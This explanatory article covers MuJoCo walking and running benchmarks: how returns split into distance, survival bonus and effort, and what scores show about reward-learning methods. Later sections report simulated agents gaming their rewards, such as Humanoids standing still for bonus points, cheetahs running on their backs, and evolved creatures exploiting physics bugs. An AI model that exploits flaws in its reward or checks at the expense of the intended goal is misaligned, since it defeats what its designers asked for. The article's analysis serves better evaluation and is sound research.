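# What simulated walking and running benchmarks show about reward-learning methods

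## The simulated robots and the methods tested on them

In simulated locomotion benchmarks, an agent moves the joints of a simulated robot to try to make it walk, hop or run. The best-known set runs on MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and how contact with the ground affects them. The tasks come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Each task therefore includes a reward function, which gives the agent a numerical reward at each time step.

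Researchers also use these robots to study agents that have no reward function to learn from and must instead learn the goal from demonstrations, rankings or a person's choices between clips of behaviour. In a typical experiment, researchers hide the environment's built-in reward function (the benchmark reward, which papers often call the "true" reward), train the agent on the other data, and then use the benchmark reward to score the agent's behaviour. A high score sometimes shows that the agent learned the goal, but these robots can also reach high scores for other reasons. Telling the cases apart takes some knowledge of the robots and of what the score adds up.

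### The robots

The Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* documentation lists eleven environments, five of which are the standard walkers and runners. At each step the agent sets a torque (a turning force) at every powered joint, and the simulator returns numbers that describe the robot, mainly heights, joint angles and velocities. The figures below are for version 5, which the foundation recommends, and come from its documentation for *Half Cheetah*, *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Ant* and *Humanoid*.

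| Robot | Body | Torques | Numbers observed | Main rule that ends an episode early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | flat (two-dimensional), one front and one back leg | 6 | 17 | none |
| Hopper | flat, one leg | 3 | 11 | torso at or below 0.7 m, or tilted by 0.2 radians or more |
| Walker2d | flat, two legs | 6 | 17 | torso outside 0.8–2.0 m, or tilted by more than 1 radian |
| Ant | three-dimensional, four legs | 8 | 105 | torso outside 0.2–1.0 m |
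| Humanoid | three-dimensional, two legs and two arms | 17 | 348 | torso outside 1.0–2.0 m |

The observation lists of Ant and Humanoid are long partly because they include more than positions and velocities. Only 27 of Ant's 105 numbers are positions and velocities, and the other 78 are contact forces. Humanoid has 45 positions and velocities, and the rest of its list covers masses, inertia and forces. The tilt limit is about 11 degrees for Hopper and about 57 degrees for Walker2d.

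By default, the observations leave out the robot's position along the track (its x-coordinate) but include its forward velocity, which determines most of the benchmark reward. A method that learns a reward for HalfCheetah could therefore recover most of the benchmark reward by picking out one of the 17 numbers in the observation.

Each episode starts from nearly the same posture, with a little random noise, and runs for at most 1,000 steps. The simulated time per step varies by robot, so a full episode lasts 50 seconds for HalfCheetah and Ant, 15 for Humanoid and 8 for Hopper and Walker2d.

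The robot models date from around 2012, and several of them come from papers on control. They became a common benchmark when Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) released *OpenAI Gym*, a collection of tasks with a shared programming interface and public scoreboards. The Farama Foundation maintains its successor, Gymnasium. Later versions changed the simulator and some details of the rewards but kept the same robot bodies, which the foundation calls "not realistic relative to actual robot systems". The Ant, for example, stands 75 cm tall and weighs 911 grams.

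### Rewards, returns and the end of an episode

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. In this work it is usually a neural network that takes in the observation and puts out the torques. The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode,

$$R = r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_T,$$

and the average return over several episodes is what papers normally print as the score.

Internally, many algorithms use a discounted return, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. If a robot earns a reward of 1 at each of 1,000 steps, its return is 1,000. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its discounted return is just under 100, and everything after step 300 contributes only about 5% of that. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the basic concepts, notes that in practice algorithms often aim to maximize the undiscounted sum but use a discount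 factor to estimate future reward. So the quantity that guides training is often not quite the one in the results table.

An episode can end because of the robot's state, which *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) calls termination, or because time has run out, which it calls truncation. OpenAI Gym had not clearly distinguished the two. In Hopper, an episode terminates if the robot falls over and is truncated if it reaches step 1,000.

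Learning algorithms need to treat terminations and truncations differently. After a termination, the robot can earn no more reward, so the algorithm sets the value of the future to zero. After a truncation, the robot could have carried on, so the algorithm uses an estimate of the reward it would have earned. Towers and colleagues illustrate this with a car that has to finish a fixed number of laps. If the finish line terminates the episode, the best policy may cross it in a way that would lead to a crash a moment later, because the episode ends before the crash. If the line only truncates the episode, the agent learns to drive as though the race went on. If a hopping robot falls at step 200 of a possible 1,000, the episode terminates and its return includes no reward for the other 800 steps.

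### Four ways to learn without the benchmark reward

Behavioural cloning trains a network to predict a demonstrator's action from its state, using recorded pairs of states and actions. This needs no reward function, and the robot does not have to move during training. When the cloned policy then controls the robot, a small mistake puts it in a posture slightly unlike any in the demonstrations. The network's predictions are worse there, so the next posture differs even more. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, give this compounding error as the reason cloning tends to work only with large amounts of data.

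Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour scores higher than the alternatives. A classic algorithm of this kind guesses a reward, trains a policy on it, compares the result with the demonstrations, and adjusts the guess so that the demonstrations score higher. The learned reward ranks whole trajectories instead of single actions, so compounding error is not a problem. However, the method can require a lot of computation because every adjustment requires another round of reinforcement learning. The researcher can inspect the final reward function or use it to train a new policy.

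Adversarial imitation grew out of the question of whether all this is necessary if the aim is only to act like the demonstrator. Ho and Ermon proved that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning amounts to searching for a policy that visits the same states, and takes the same actions in them, about as often as the demonstrator does. In theory, the match is exact if there are no restrictions on the reward function. Their algorithm aims for this match directly. In each round, as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes it, the current policy produces some trajectories, a classifier is trained to distinguish them from the demonstrator's, and the policy is adjusted slightly to make its behaviour harder to distinguish. The classifier's output serves as a reward that changes during training. If the policy matched the demonstrator perfectly, the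 classifier would have no difference to detect, so its final output need not contain much information about the goal.

Preference-based reward learning does not need demonstrations, which helps with robots that no person could steer by hand. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), three processes run side by side. The policy trains by reinforcement learning on the current estimate of the reward. The system picks pairs of clips from the robot's recent behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a person marks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. A separate network adjusts its reward estimate so that the clips people preferred tend to get higher totals. Contractors answered a typical query in three to five seconds, so each experiment with human labels took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

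Inverse reinforcement learning and the preference method are forms of reward learning, since they infer a reward function and train a policy on it. Cloning and adversarial imitation are forms of imitation learning, where success means reproducing the behaviour. Papers score all four methods with the same metric, which makes this difference easy to miss.

### Why researchers compare them on these robots

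The simulated robots have reward functions written in a few lines of code, which gives researchers something to check a learned reward against that they usually lack when learning from human judgement. Christiano and colleagues reason that if a reward function generated the preferences, an agent that learned from those preferences should earn a high return under that function, ideally almost as high as an agent trained on it directly.

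Researchers can also use the benchmark reward to produce training data easily. They train an agent on the reward and record as many of its runs as the study needs, which is useful for a robot like Humanoid because no person can operate its 17 torques at once. Stopping the training early gives a mediocre demonstrator, which is useful when a study needs runs of different quality to rank.

In some of their experiments, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human judge with a formula that always selects the clip with the higher benchmark reward. These synthetic labels take almost no effort to produce, so they could be tested more extensively. On the simulated robots, the curves for synthetic labels average five training runs and cover 350, 700 and 1,400 labels, while the curves for human labels each show a single run with 700.

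A new method can also be compared with many published results, since the Farama Foundation says that "hundreds if not thousands" of papers use these environments. Brockman and colleagues, who designed the original library, promised a new version number for every change to an environment because results from before and after a change would not be comparable. They also acknowledged that reinforcement learning usually has no hidden test, whereas contestants in supervised learning never see the answers to the test set. Researchers therefore have to check that an algorithm does not merely fit the tasks on which its developers tuned it. This problem remains when the benchmark reward is hidden from the learner, because the researchers can still look at the score while they adjust their settings.

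Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms such as TD3 and SAC can also now solve even the most complex of these tasks, according to the Farama Foundation. This is probably only a limited drawback for testing reward learning. If an algorithm can make Humanoid run with the benchmark reward but not with a learned one, the learned reward is the likely cause. Success is harder to interpret, because a strong algorithm may learn to run from almost any reward that roughly favours forward movement.

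The deeper problem is that the score is meant to measure how well a method recovers a person's intention, but a short formula has taken the intention's place. The case for reward learning rests on goals that nobody knows how to write down, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, the examples Christiano and colleagues open with. On the standard robots, somebody has already written the goal down as a formula that combines forward velocity, effort and (except on HalfCheetah) not falling over. The demonstrator is trained on that formula, the synthetic judge uses it to compare pairs of clips, and the final score is computed from it, so no person's intention enters at any point.

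The benchmark rewards penalise large torques, which a person watching a clip cannot see. Christiano and colleagues therefore dropped the penalty from their experiments, judging that rewards with it represented human preferences poorly. They also trained Hopper to do backflips, using 900 comparisons in under an hour. No reward function existed to score the backflips, so the evidence consists of videos. They say that cases without a reward function are the ones where the method would be useful in practice.

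The score also measures only behaviour. Ho and Ermon remark that researchers evaluate many inverse reinforcement learning algorithms by the actions the learned reward leads to, not by the reward itself. A badly mistaken reward therefore gets a full score if it happens to produce fast running.

Some later benchmarks have no reward formula. CHAI's *NeurIPS MineRL BASALT Competition Launches* (2021) announced a contest, run with help from members of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, on Minecraft tasks that have no reward function and are judged by people. This is closer to the situation reward learning is meant for, but scoring is slower and less repeatable. Failures on the simulated robots are still informative, since a method that cannot recover a one-line reward formula from clean data is unlikely to learn a task like scrambling an egg. Successes are harder to interpret, and what they show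 depends on exactly what the formula rewards.

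## Working out what a return contains: distance, survival and effort

The five standard robots share one pattern of benchmark reward. At each time step the robot earns

$$r_t = w\,\frac{x_{t+1}-x_t}{\Delta t} + b - c\,\lVert a_t\rVert^2 - k_t,$$

where $x_t$ is its position along the track, $\Delta t$ is the simulated time per step and $a_t$ is the list of torques. The first term is the forward reward, which is velocity multiplied by a weight $w$. The constant $b$ is the survival bonus, paid while the robot has not fallen. The control cost charges for effort by adding up the squares of the torques, so one joint at full torque costs twice as much as two joints at half torque. The last term, $k_t$, charges for hard contact with the ground and applies only to Ant and Humanoid. The Farama Foundation gives these default values for version 5:

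| Robot | Forward weight $w$ | Survival bonus $b$ | Control weight $c$ | Contact cost $k_t$ | Time step $\Delta t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1 | none | 0.1 | none | 0.05 s |
| Hopper | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | none | 0.008 s |
| Walker2d | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | none | 0.008 s |
| Ant | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0005 × squared contact forces | 0.05 s |
| Humanoid | 1.25 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.0000005 × squared contact forces, with a cap | 0.015 s |

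The Humanoid row needs some care because the Farama Foundation's page for that robot is inconsistent in two places. It gives the simulator's internal step as 0.001 seconds but uses 0.003 to calculate the agent's time step of 0.015 seconds. The 0.015 is right, since each agent step consists of five internal steps of 0.003 seconds. The page also lists a cap of 10 for the contact cost, but the formula applies it to the squared force and the parameter list applies it to the cost itself. If the cap applied to the squared force, the contact cost could never exceed 0.000005 per step, so the designers probably meant it to apply to the cost.

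### Why the forward reward is a distance

The forward reward looks like a payment for speed. Over a whole episode of $N$ steps, though, the position at the end of each step is also the position at the start of the next, so everything in the middle cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} w\,\frac{x_{t+1}-x_t}{\Delta t} = \frac{w}{\Delta t}\,(x_N - x_0).$$

Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. What remains is the net distance $D = x_N - x_0$, multiplied by a constant. The return is therefore

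$$R = \frac{w}{\Delta t}\,D + bN - \text{costs}.$$

The forward reward depends only on the robot's net forward distance. A steady run earns the same as a series of sprints and pauses if both finish at the same place, and a robot that runs ten metres forward and ten metres back earns nothing. Sideways movement also earns nothing, so an Ant running at 45 degrees to the track earns about 71% of what it would earn running straight along it at the same speed.

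We can put each term on a common scale using the constants from the table. The figures below assume a full episode of 1,000 steps, and the last column assumes every joint is at its torque limit throughout.

| Robot | Points per metre | Survival bonus, full episode | Distance worth the same | Largest possible control cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 20 | 0 | – | 600 |
| Hopper | 125 | 1,000 | 8 m | 3 |
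| Walker2d | 125 | 1,000 | 8 m | 6 |
| Ant | 20 | 1,000 | 50 m | 4,000 |
| Humanoid | 83 | 5,000 | 60 m | 272 |

A metre is worth six times as much to Hopper as to HalfCheetah, purely because Hopper's time step is shorter. Returns on different robots are therefore in different units, and averaging them across robots mixes those units. (A normalised score, which rescales each return between a random policy and an expert, removes this problem but leaves the survival bonus inside the number.)

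The survival bonus is modest for Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, where it equals the reward for moving at 1 metre per second. For Humanoid it equals the reward for running at 4 metres per second, and the robot receives it even when standing still.

Effort hardly matters for Hopper and Walker2d. A Hopper that applied full torque at every joint for the whole episode would lose 3 points, equal to the reward for about 2.4 centimetres of forward travel. Ant is the exception among the five. If its torques are drawn uniformly at random between the limits, the control cost averages about 1.33 per step, which is more than the survival bonus. An Ant that moves this way for a full episode without travelling scores roughly −330 before any contact cost, while one that stands without using its joints scores close to 1,000.

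### Converting a score into metres

To recover the distance from a published return, subtract the survival bonus and undo the scaling:

$$D = \frac{\Delta t}{w}\,(R - bN + \text{costs}).$$

Papers rarely report the costs, and many don't report the episode length either. Leaving out the costs and assuming the full 1,000 steps still gives a lower bound on the distance, because costs are never negative and episodes never run past 1,000 steps. The formula is linear, so it also works on average returns.

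HalfCheetah has no survival bonus to subtract, so a return of 10,000 gives 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 metres in 50 seconds, or 10 metres per second. Correcting for the effort penalty would raise the distance to at most 530 metres, so the return is almost entirely a measure of distance.

A Hopper return of 3,200 includes a survival bonus of 1,000 points, almost a third of the total, for staying upright. The other 2,200 points correspond to travelling 17.6 metres in 8 seconds, or about 2.2 metres per second.

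A Humanoid return of 6,000 contains 5,000 points of survival bonus. The remaining 1,000 points, multiplied by 0.015 and divided by 1.25, come to 12 metres in 15 seconds. That is 0.8 metres per second, slower than an ordinary walk. The actual distance could be about 3 metres greater, because control costs are subtracted from the return.

The bonus also distorts comparisons between methods. If one method scores 5,500 on Humanoid and another scores 6,000, the second score is 9% higher. But if both robots stay up for the full episode and use the same small amount of effort, the second robot travels about twice as far (12 metres rather than 6). On HalfCheetah, a 9% higher score means roughly 9% more distance.

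Episode length matters most for middling scores. A Hopper that stands motionless for 1,000 steps earns about 1,000 points, and so does one that runs at 3 metres per second and falls after 250 steps, having covered 6 metres in 2 seconds. Ruling out the motionless robot requires the average episode length or the distance, and neither can be worked out from the average return alone. Anyone running the experiment can get this information easily in version 5 of the Farama Foundation's environment, which returns each reward term separately at every step, along with the robot's position. For a paper that printed only returns, the lower bound is usually the best available.

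A claim that a method "reached the threshold" on Hopper can mean quite different speeds, because published reward thresholds differ. The Farama Foundation lists 3,800, which corresponds to at least 22 metres over a full 8-second episode, or 2.8 metres per second. EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)*, the documentation of a library that runs many copies of these environments in parallel, lists 6,000, which would take 40 metres in the same time, or 5 metres per second.

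### What discounting changes

The cancellation above works only if every step counts equally. Once training discounts later rewards, the middle positions no longer drop out. Measuring position from the start, so that $x_0 = 0$, the discounted sum of the movements is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\,(x_{t+1}-x_t) = \gamma^{N-1}x_N + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{N-1}\gamma^{t-1}x_t.$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the robot's positions over the episode, with most of the weight on early positions. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 steps, the final position gets a weight of about 0.00004. The reported score therefore depends on where the robot finishes, while the training objective, computed from the start of the episode, depends mainly on how fast the robot moves early on.

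The discounted return used in training and the undiscounted return reported in results can rank policies differently. For example, with no penalty for effort, a HalfCheetah that sprints at 10 metres per second for 100 steps, then flips over and lies there, covers 50 metres and scores 1,000. One that runs steadily at 5 metres per second covers 250 metres and scores 5,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, the first has a discounted return of about 634 and the second about 500. Training to maximise discounted return would therefore favour the first policy, even though its reported score is a fifth of the second's.

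In practice the conflict is milder. Algorithms such as TD3 also try to improve the actions in states from late in the episode, so they train the robot out of lying on its back. But the example shows why a learned policy can fall short of the best possible score even when nothing is wrong with the reward it learned from.

The same discount factor also covers a different length of time on each robot. A factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of roughly 100 steps, which is 5 seconds for HalfCheetah and Ant, 1.5 seconds for Humanoid and 0.8 seconds for Hopper and Walker2d.

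Discounting also weakens the survival bonus relative to the reward for an immediate dive. Without discounting, a Hopper that stands for a full episode earns as much as one that dives 8 metres forward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value of standing shrinks to about 100 points, which an immediate dive of 0.8 metres would match. Steady walking doesn't gain on standing, because discounting reduces the survival bonus and the reward for constant speed by the same proportion.

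The time limit creates another difference between what an algorithm is trained to do and what its score measures. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) compared treating the time limit as a termination with treating it as a truncation, using TD3 with a discount factor of 0.99 on versions of these robots in PyBullet, a different physics simulator. Truncation gave significantly better results, particularly on Ant and HalfCheetah, whose episodes more often last until the limit. An algorithm trained this way optimizes for a run with no fixed end, but its score covers only the first 1,000 steps.

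### Standing still for 5,000 points

The Humanoid task shows how badly the survival bonus can mislead. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) looked for the simplest method that could solve the standard tasks. Each policy was a single matrix that converted the robot's state into torques, with no neural network. Training nudged the numbers in the matrix in random directions, ran an episode with each nudge and with its opposite, and moved the matrix towards the nudges that earned more reward.

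They pointed out that a Humanoid standing still for 1,000 steps earns 5,000 points minus a small charge for the torques that keep it upright. If it topples forward at the very end, it earns slightly more than 5,000, because its centre of mass moves along the track as it falls. (Half a metre of this would add about 42 points.)

Researchers at the time often compared methods by the number of episodes each needed to reach a set return. For Humanoid, one earlier paper used a threshold of 2,500 and another used 5,280. Mania and colleagues did not consider either meaningful for locomotion, and the conversion to metres supports their view. A robot passes 2,500 by standing for a little over half the episode. Reaching 5,280 over a full episode requires about 3.4 metres of travel in 15 seconds, ignoring any penalty for effort. A policy could also reach 5,280 by running well and falling early, but the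 threshold doesn't distinguish that policy from one that shuffles.

They instead used 6,000, a threshold from a third paper. Standing still cannot produce a return that high, so reaching it requires some movement, but by the calculation above, 12 metres is enough.

The weakness is specific to Humanoid. For the other robots, Mania and colleagues kept the thresholds of the paper that had used 5,280, and these are more reliable. The Walker2d threshold was 4,390, or at least 27 metres in 8 seconds at the current weights, with over three quarters of the points coming from distance. The HalfCheetah threshold was 3,430, or at least 171 metres in 50 seconds.

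The survival bonus also hindered training, because the random search settled on policies that made the robots stand still for a thousand steps. A search has to try policies that fall over early before it finds one that walks, and the bonus makes those early attempts score lower than standing still. Mania and colleagues therefore subtracted the bonus during training. They guessed that its designers had added it to help policies that choose actions partly at random, which keep the robot moving whether or not movement increases the reward.

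The evaluation scores included the survival bonus, which the policies had never trained on. Adding it back was reasonable because it made the scores comparable with other published results. The best Humanoid policies averaged over 11,500, the highest figure in the literature at that point. After subtracting 5,000 for survival, the remaining return corresponds to at least 78 metres, or a little over 5 metres per second. The policies must have been running, because the formula allows no other way to score this far above 5,000.

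The formula doesn't show how they ran, though. Across 100 random seeds (separate training runs that differ only in their random numbers), the search found Humanoids that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion. All of these gaits earn the forward reward as long as the robot ends up further along the track.

### Why the bonus is there anyway

Reda and colleagues tested whether removing the survival bonus helps in the PyBullet version of Walker2d. They trained TD3 with a survival bonus of 0, 1 or 5 per step, ran each setting ten times, and scored all of the policies without any bonus. If the bonus had counted, the policies trained with a bonus of 5 would have collected up to 5,000 points for balancing.

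The default bonus of 1 clearly did best. With no bonus, the robot had great difficulty finding a basic walking gait, and training got stuck on falling forward. With a bonus of 5, the robot learned to balance but never took a step.

So removing the bonus made the random search of Mania and colleagues work and made TD3 fail. The experiments differ in several ways, including the simulator and the robot, and nobody has isolated the cause. One possible cause is discounting. The random search compares undiscounted totals for whole episodes, so with the bonus, standing for 1,000 steps scores much higher than falling early. TD3 with a discount factor of 0.99 gives those later steps little weight at the start of an episode, so it is more likely to learn a quick lunge unless the bonus offsets the gain. Another possible cause is the noise that TD3 adds to its actions, which fits the guess that the bonus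 was meant for policies with some randomness.

Reda and colleagues also tried policies that output target joint angles and leave a simple controller to work out the torques. These policies got stuck on standing more easily, because one fixed set of angles is enough to hold a pose and collect the bonus. The problem was worst in Walker2d. To get past it, they first trained the robot from a wider range of starting postures and then returned to the usual start.

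The evidence here is one robot in one simulator with one algorithm, so the value of 1 shouldn't be treated as a general optimum. The broader pattern seems fairly safe, since two unrelated algorithms both produced motionless robots when the bonus was large. A survival bonus can be a good training aid and a bad thing to leave in a measurement. For someone evaluating a reward-learning method, the useful part of the experiment is its design: training rewards can differ as much as the researcher likes, provided that the final score uses one common formula without the bonus. (The bonus works together with the termination condition, which can itself tell the learner something about the task.)

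### The same name can mean a different score

All conversions so far use the version 5 defaults. Most published results predate version 5, and the formulas and robots have changed between versions, sometimes because of bugs.

Before version 5, the environments gave the survival bonus on every step, including the one on which the robot fell. With the default termination condition, the episode ends on that step, so the mistake added one bonus per fall, which is 1 point for Hopper and 5 for Humanoid. That difference is too small to notice in a results table, but the Farama Foundation reports faster learning since the correction, perhaps because the step that ends in a fall no longer receives the same bonus as a good one.

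In versions 2 and 3 of Ant and Humanoid, the contact cost depended on which release of the MuJoCo simulator the researcher had installed. Users reported in the GitHub thread *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* that contact forces were zero under MuJoCo 2.0, so rewards differed from those under older releases. Years later, JamesKCS (2022), in *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2*, ran 10 million steps of random actions without seeing a non-zero contact force. In version 4, a bug kept the contact cost at zero for Humanoid, and Ant left it out unless the user switched it on. Version 5 includes it for both.

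For Ant, at least, the contact penalty has little effect on the score. The Farama Foundation's version clips each of the 78 contact numbers to between −1 and 1, so the penalty can't exceed 0.039 per step, or 39 points over a full episode. That equals the reward for moving forward about 2 metres, so the penalty can't explain a gap of several hundred points between two Ant results.

Other changes altered the robots but not the reward formula. In versions 2 to 4, Walker2d had a friction value of 1.9 on its left foot and 0.9 on its right, so the right foot slid more easily. The Farama Foundation set both to 1.9 in version 5. A return of 4,000 still converts to the same number of metres, but the policies that earned it before and after the change controlled slightly different bodies. The Humanoid model also changed slightly when version 0.21 of the Gym library came out, but the environment kept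 its name. The Farama Foundation warns that Humanoid results from before and after that release are not comparable, even if both are labelled "Humanoid-v2".

As a rough guide to comparing results, the Farama Foundation says that versions 2 and 3 train identically with default settings. Version 4 is comparable with them except on Ant and Humanoid. Version 5 differs from version 4 on most robots, but HalfCheetah behaves identically in both. HalfCheetah is therefore the safest robot for comparing papers from different years, and also the one whose score has no survival bonus.

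Version 3 let users change the reward weights, version 4 removed some of this freedom and version 5 restored it, so the default settings can't be assumed. Older logs of separate reward terms also need a little care, because the Farama Foundation found that the entry for control cost sometimes held the contact cost and that the recorded position could lag by one simulator step.

The same version name can also refer to different code in different libraries. EnvPool implements versions 4 and 5 and keeps the version 2 and 3 names as aliases for compatibility. An experiment run in EnvPool could therefore be truthfully reported as using "Hopper-v3" even though it ran newer code.

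Some current papers keep only the robots and change both the simulator and the rewards. In *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient*, You, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained policies from camera images on Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid, which they call a MuJoCo benchmark. They rebuilt the tasks in another simulator, Genesis, with a time step of 0.01 seconds for every robot. They still reward forward velocity, but most of their reward functions add terms for height, posture or heading, and Ant's has no penalty for control effort. For Hopper and Humanoid, the reward falls steeply when the body drops below its normal height. At 10 centimetres below, the penalty is 2 points per step, which cancels the reward for moving forward at 2 metres per second.

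You et al. explain all of this in an appendix, but someone who looks only at the plots could badly misread the returns. On their Humanoid, a robot that stands upright and faces forward earns about 1.1 points per step, leaving aside the small height and effort terms, while the standard Humanoid earns 5. A return of 4,000 over 1,000 steps would mean roughly 29 metres of travel under their formula, but under the standard one it is less than a robot earns for standing still.

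## Checking whether distance matches the intended behaviour

After converting a return into metres, a reader knows roughly how far the robot went and can then check whether distance is what the designer wanted. Someone who asks for a robot that runs could want it to go as far as possible, hold a particular speed, or move in a particular way, such as upright, smoothly and without slamming its feet into the ground. A robot can meet any one of these goals and fail the other two.

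The forward reward matches the first goal exactly because it adds up to net distance multiplied by a constant. It matches the second goal only if the desired speed is the highest the robot can reach. If the desired pace is a 1 metre per second walk, a Hopper that runs at 3 metres per second still earns three times the forward reward of one that keeps to that pace. The forward reward does not specify how the robot should move.

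Other parts of the benchmark also affect how the agent moves, but only weakly. The control cost is negligible on Hopper and Walker2d, as is the contact cost on Ant. The termination conditions exclude some postures, but Ant's rule checks the torso's height and not whether it is upside down, and HalfCheetah has no posture rule.

### Unwanted gaits and the terms that allow them

A well-known example of unwanted movement is a HalfCheetah that travels on its back. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) shows a video of one trained with the Normalized Advantage Function algorithm. Irpan's best guess is that the robot first learned by chance that falling forward earned more reward than standing still, then learned that one large push turned the fall into a backflip, which earned slightly more. Once it flipped reliably, learning to wriggle forward on its back was probably easier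 than learning to get up and run.

Irpan calls this a poor local optimum, meaning that training settled on a mediocre behaviour because every small change to it made the reward worse. He doesn't count it as reward hacking, which to him implies a clever solution that gets more reward than the intended one. He gives no score for the run, so the video isn't evidence that a HalfCheetah on its back can score as well as one on its feet.

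The two would receive the same reward for the same distance and effort, because neither the forward reward nor the control cost depends on orientation, and no termination condition ends the episode after a flip. On Hopper, the tilt limit would have ended the episode partway through the backflip.

Mania and colleagues found Humanoids hopping on one leg or walking backwards. The task allows this because its termination condition checks only the height of the torso, and its reward formula does not depend on which way the robot faces or how many legs it uses.

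Higher torque limits can also raise the score while making the movement worse. Reda and colleagues describe a 2019 thesis by Farzad Abdolhosseini, who multiplied the robots' default torque limits by factors between 0.6 and 1.6. Higher limits led to higher returns, and below a certain limit the robots couldn't learn to walk. Reda and colleagues warn that high limits tend to produce unnatural movement. On Hopper and Walker2d, the control cost is too small to prevent this.

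In simulated evolution, the physics can be the problem. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) cites "Sims' Law", named after Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures in a simulated world. Sims warned in 1994 that evolution would inevitably find and exploit any bug that leaks energy into the simulation, even a rounding error. The reward does not cause such a bug, but a distance reward favours exploiting it, because metres gained from a physics error count as much as any others.

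### Wrong rewards and silent rewards

A wrong reward needs a different remedy from one that merely leaves out part of the intended behaviour. A wrong reward gives more points to behaviour that the designer considers worse. Irpan describes a robot arm that was supposed to pick up a Lego block. Its reward depended on the height of the block's bottom face, so the arm learned to tip the block over. In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) had twelve graduate students write rewards for an arm that opens a cabinet. Two of the rewards had a sign error, so the arm scored more for moving away from the cabinet.

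A reward can give the same number of points to behaviours that the designer would tell apart. HalfCheetah's reward doesn't depend on the robot's orientation, and Humanoid's doesn't depend on which way the robot faces. These omissions do no harm as long as the wanted gait is also the fastest. If an unwanted gait is even slightly faster, it earns more reward, and a good learning algorithm will tend to find it. Whether an omission matters therefore depends on the robot's body and the physics as well as on the reward formula.

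Anyone with several training runs can investigate an odd gait by comparing its return with the best return from a normal gait on the same robot:

- If the odd gait earns clearly less, the reward already ranks the two correctly and training got stuck. Irpan's explanation of the HalfCheetah fits this pattern.
- If the two earn about the same, the reward is silent about the difference.
- If the odd gait earns more, better training won't remove it. A designer who objects to the gait has to change the formula or, if the gait exploits a bug, the simulator.

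If training on the benchmark reward itself sometimes produces a strange gait, the same gait in a policy trained on a learned reward may not mean that the learned reward is bad.

### How the Control Suite scores movement

The DeepMind Control Suite runs on the same physics engine and has its own versions of most of the standard robots. Its rewards are based on whether a quantity, such as height or speed, is within a desired range. The basic tool is a function called *tolerance*:

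$$\text{tolerance}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ is within the bounds,} \\ f(d/m) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest bound and $m$ is a margin that the designer sets. The function $f$ starts at 1 and falls smoothly to a chosen value at the edge of the margin. With a linear $f$ that reaches zero there, the result is $1 - d/m$. For example, if the torso should be at least 1.2 metres high and the margin is 0.6 metres, a torso at 0.9 metres earns 0.5. Without a margin, anything outside the bounds earns zero.

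Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2020) point out in *dm_control* that because each reward term is between 0 and 1, designers can average or multiply several terms and stay in that range. Averaging, unlike multiplying, lets a robot make up for bad posture with speed. If the robot moves at full speed while lying on the ground, averaging a speed term of 1 with a posture term of 0 gives 0.5, whereas multiplying them gives 0.

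Speed stops earning extra reward above a target. For the Cheetah task, the reward at velocity $v$ (in metres per second) is

$$r(v) = \max(0, \min(v/10,\, 1)),$$

so a robot at 10 metres per second earns the maximum and one at 12 earns no more. Moving backwards earns zero instead of a negative reward, which means that the score no longer measures net distance. A robot that spent half its time moving forward at 2 metres per second and half moving backward at the same speed would score about 100 out of 1,000 without getting anywhere. Under the standard forward reward it would earn nothing.

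The suite does not end an episode when the robot falls, and the standard evaluation lasts 1,000 steps. Scores therefore range from 0 to 1,000, except on one task with unbounded rewards, which the benchmark set leaves out. A robot that falls can earn more only by doing what the task rewards, with no separate survival bonus.

The posture terms vary by robot. Walker's and Hopper's rewards both combine forward speed with torso height, and Walker's also includes a term for keeping the torso upright. Cheetah has no posture term, so the Control Suite would also reward a HalfCheetah for running on its back. Humanoid's tasks set target speeds of 0, 1 and 10 metres per second but allow running backwards or sideways. The designers deliberately allowed this because it makes exploration easier.

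They also ran several learning algorithms on every task and revised the task until they were satisfied that the physics couldn't be exploited and that at least one algorithm solved it correctly. This kind of testing can reveal a wrong reward only if somebody looks at the behaviour as well as the score.

### Two gaits that swap places

Suppose one Walker2d runs upright at 4 metres per second, and another scrambles at 6 metres per second with its torso at 0.9 metres. Both stay within the standard termination limits. The table compares the standard benchmark reward, ignoring penalties, with a simplified reward in the Control Suite's style. The simplified reward multiplies the height term from the earlier example by a speed term that reaches 1 at 4 metres per second.

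| | Upright run | Low scramble |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in 8 seconds | 32 m | 48 m |
| Standard return, with survival bonus | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| Speed term | 1 | 1 |
| Height term | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score from the product, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 500 |

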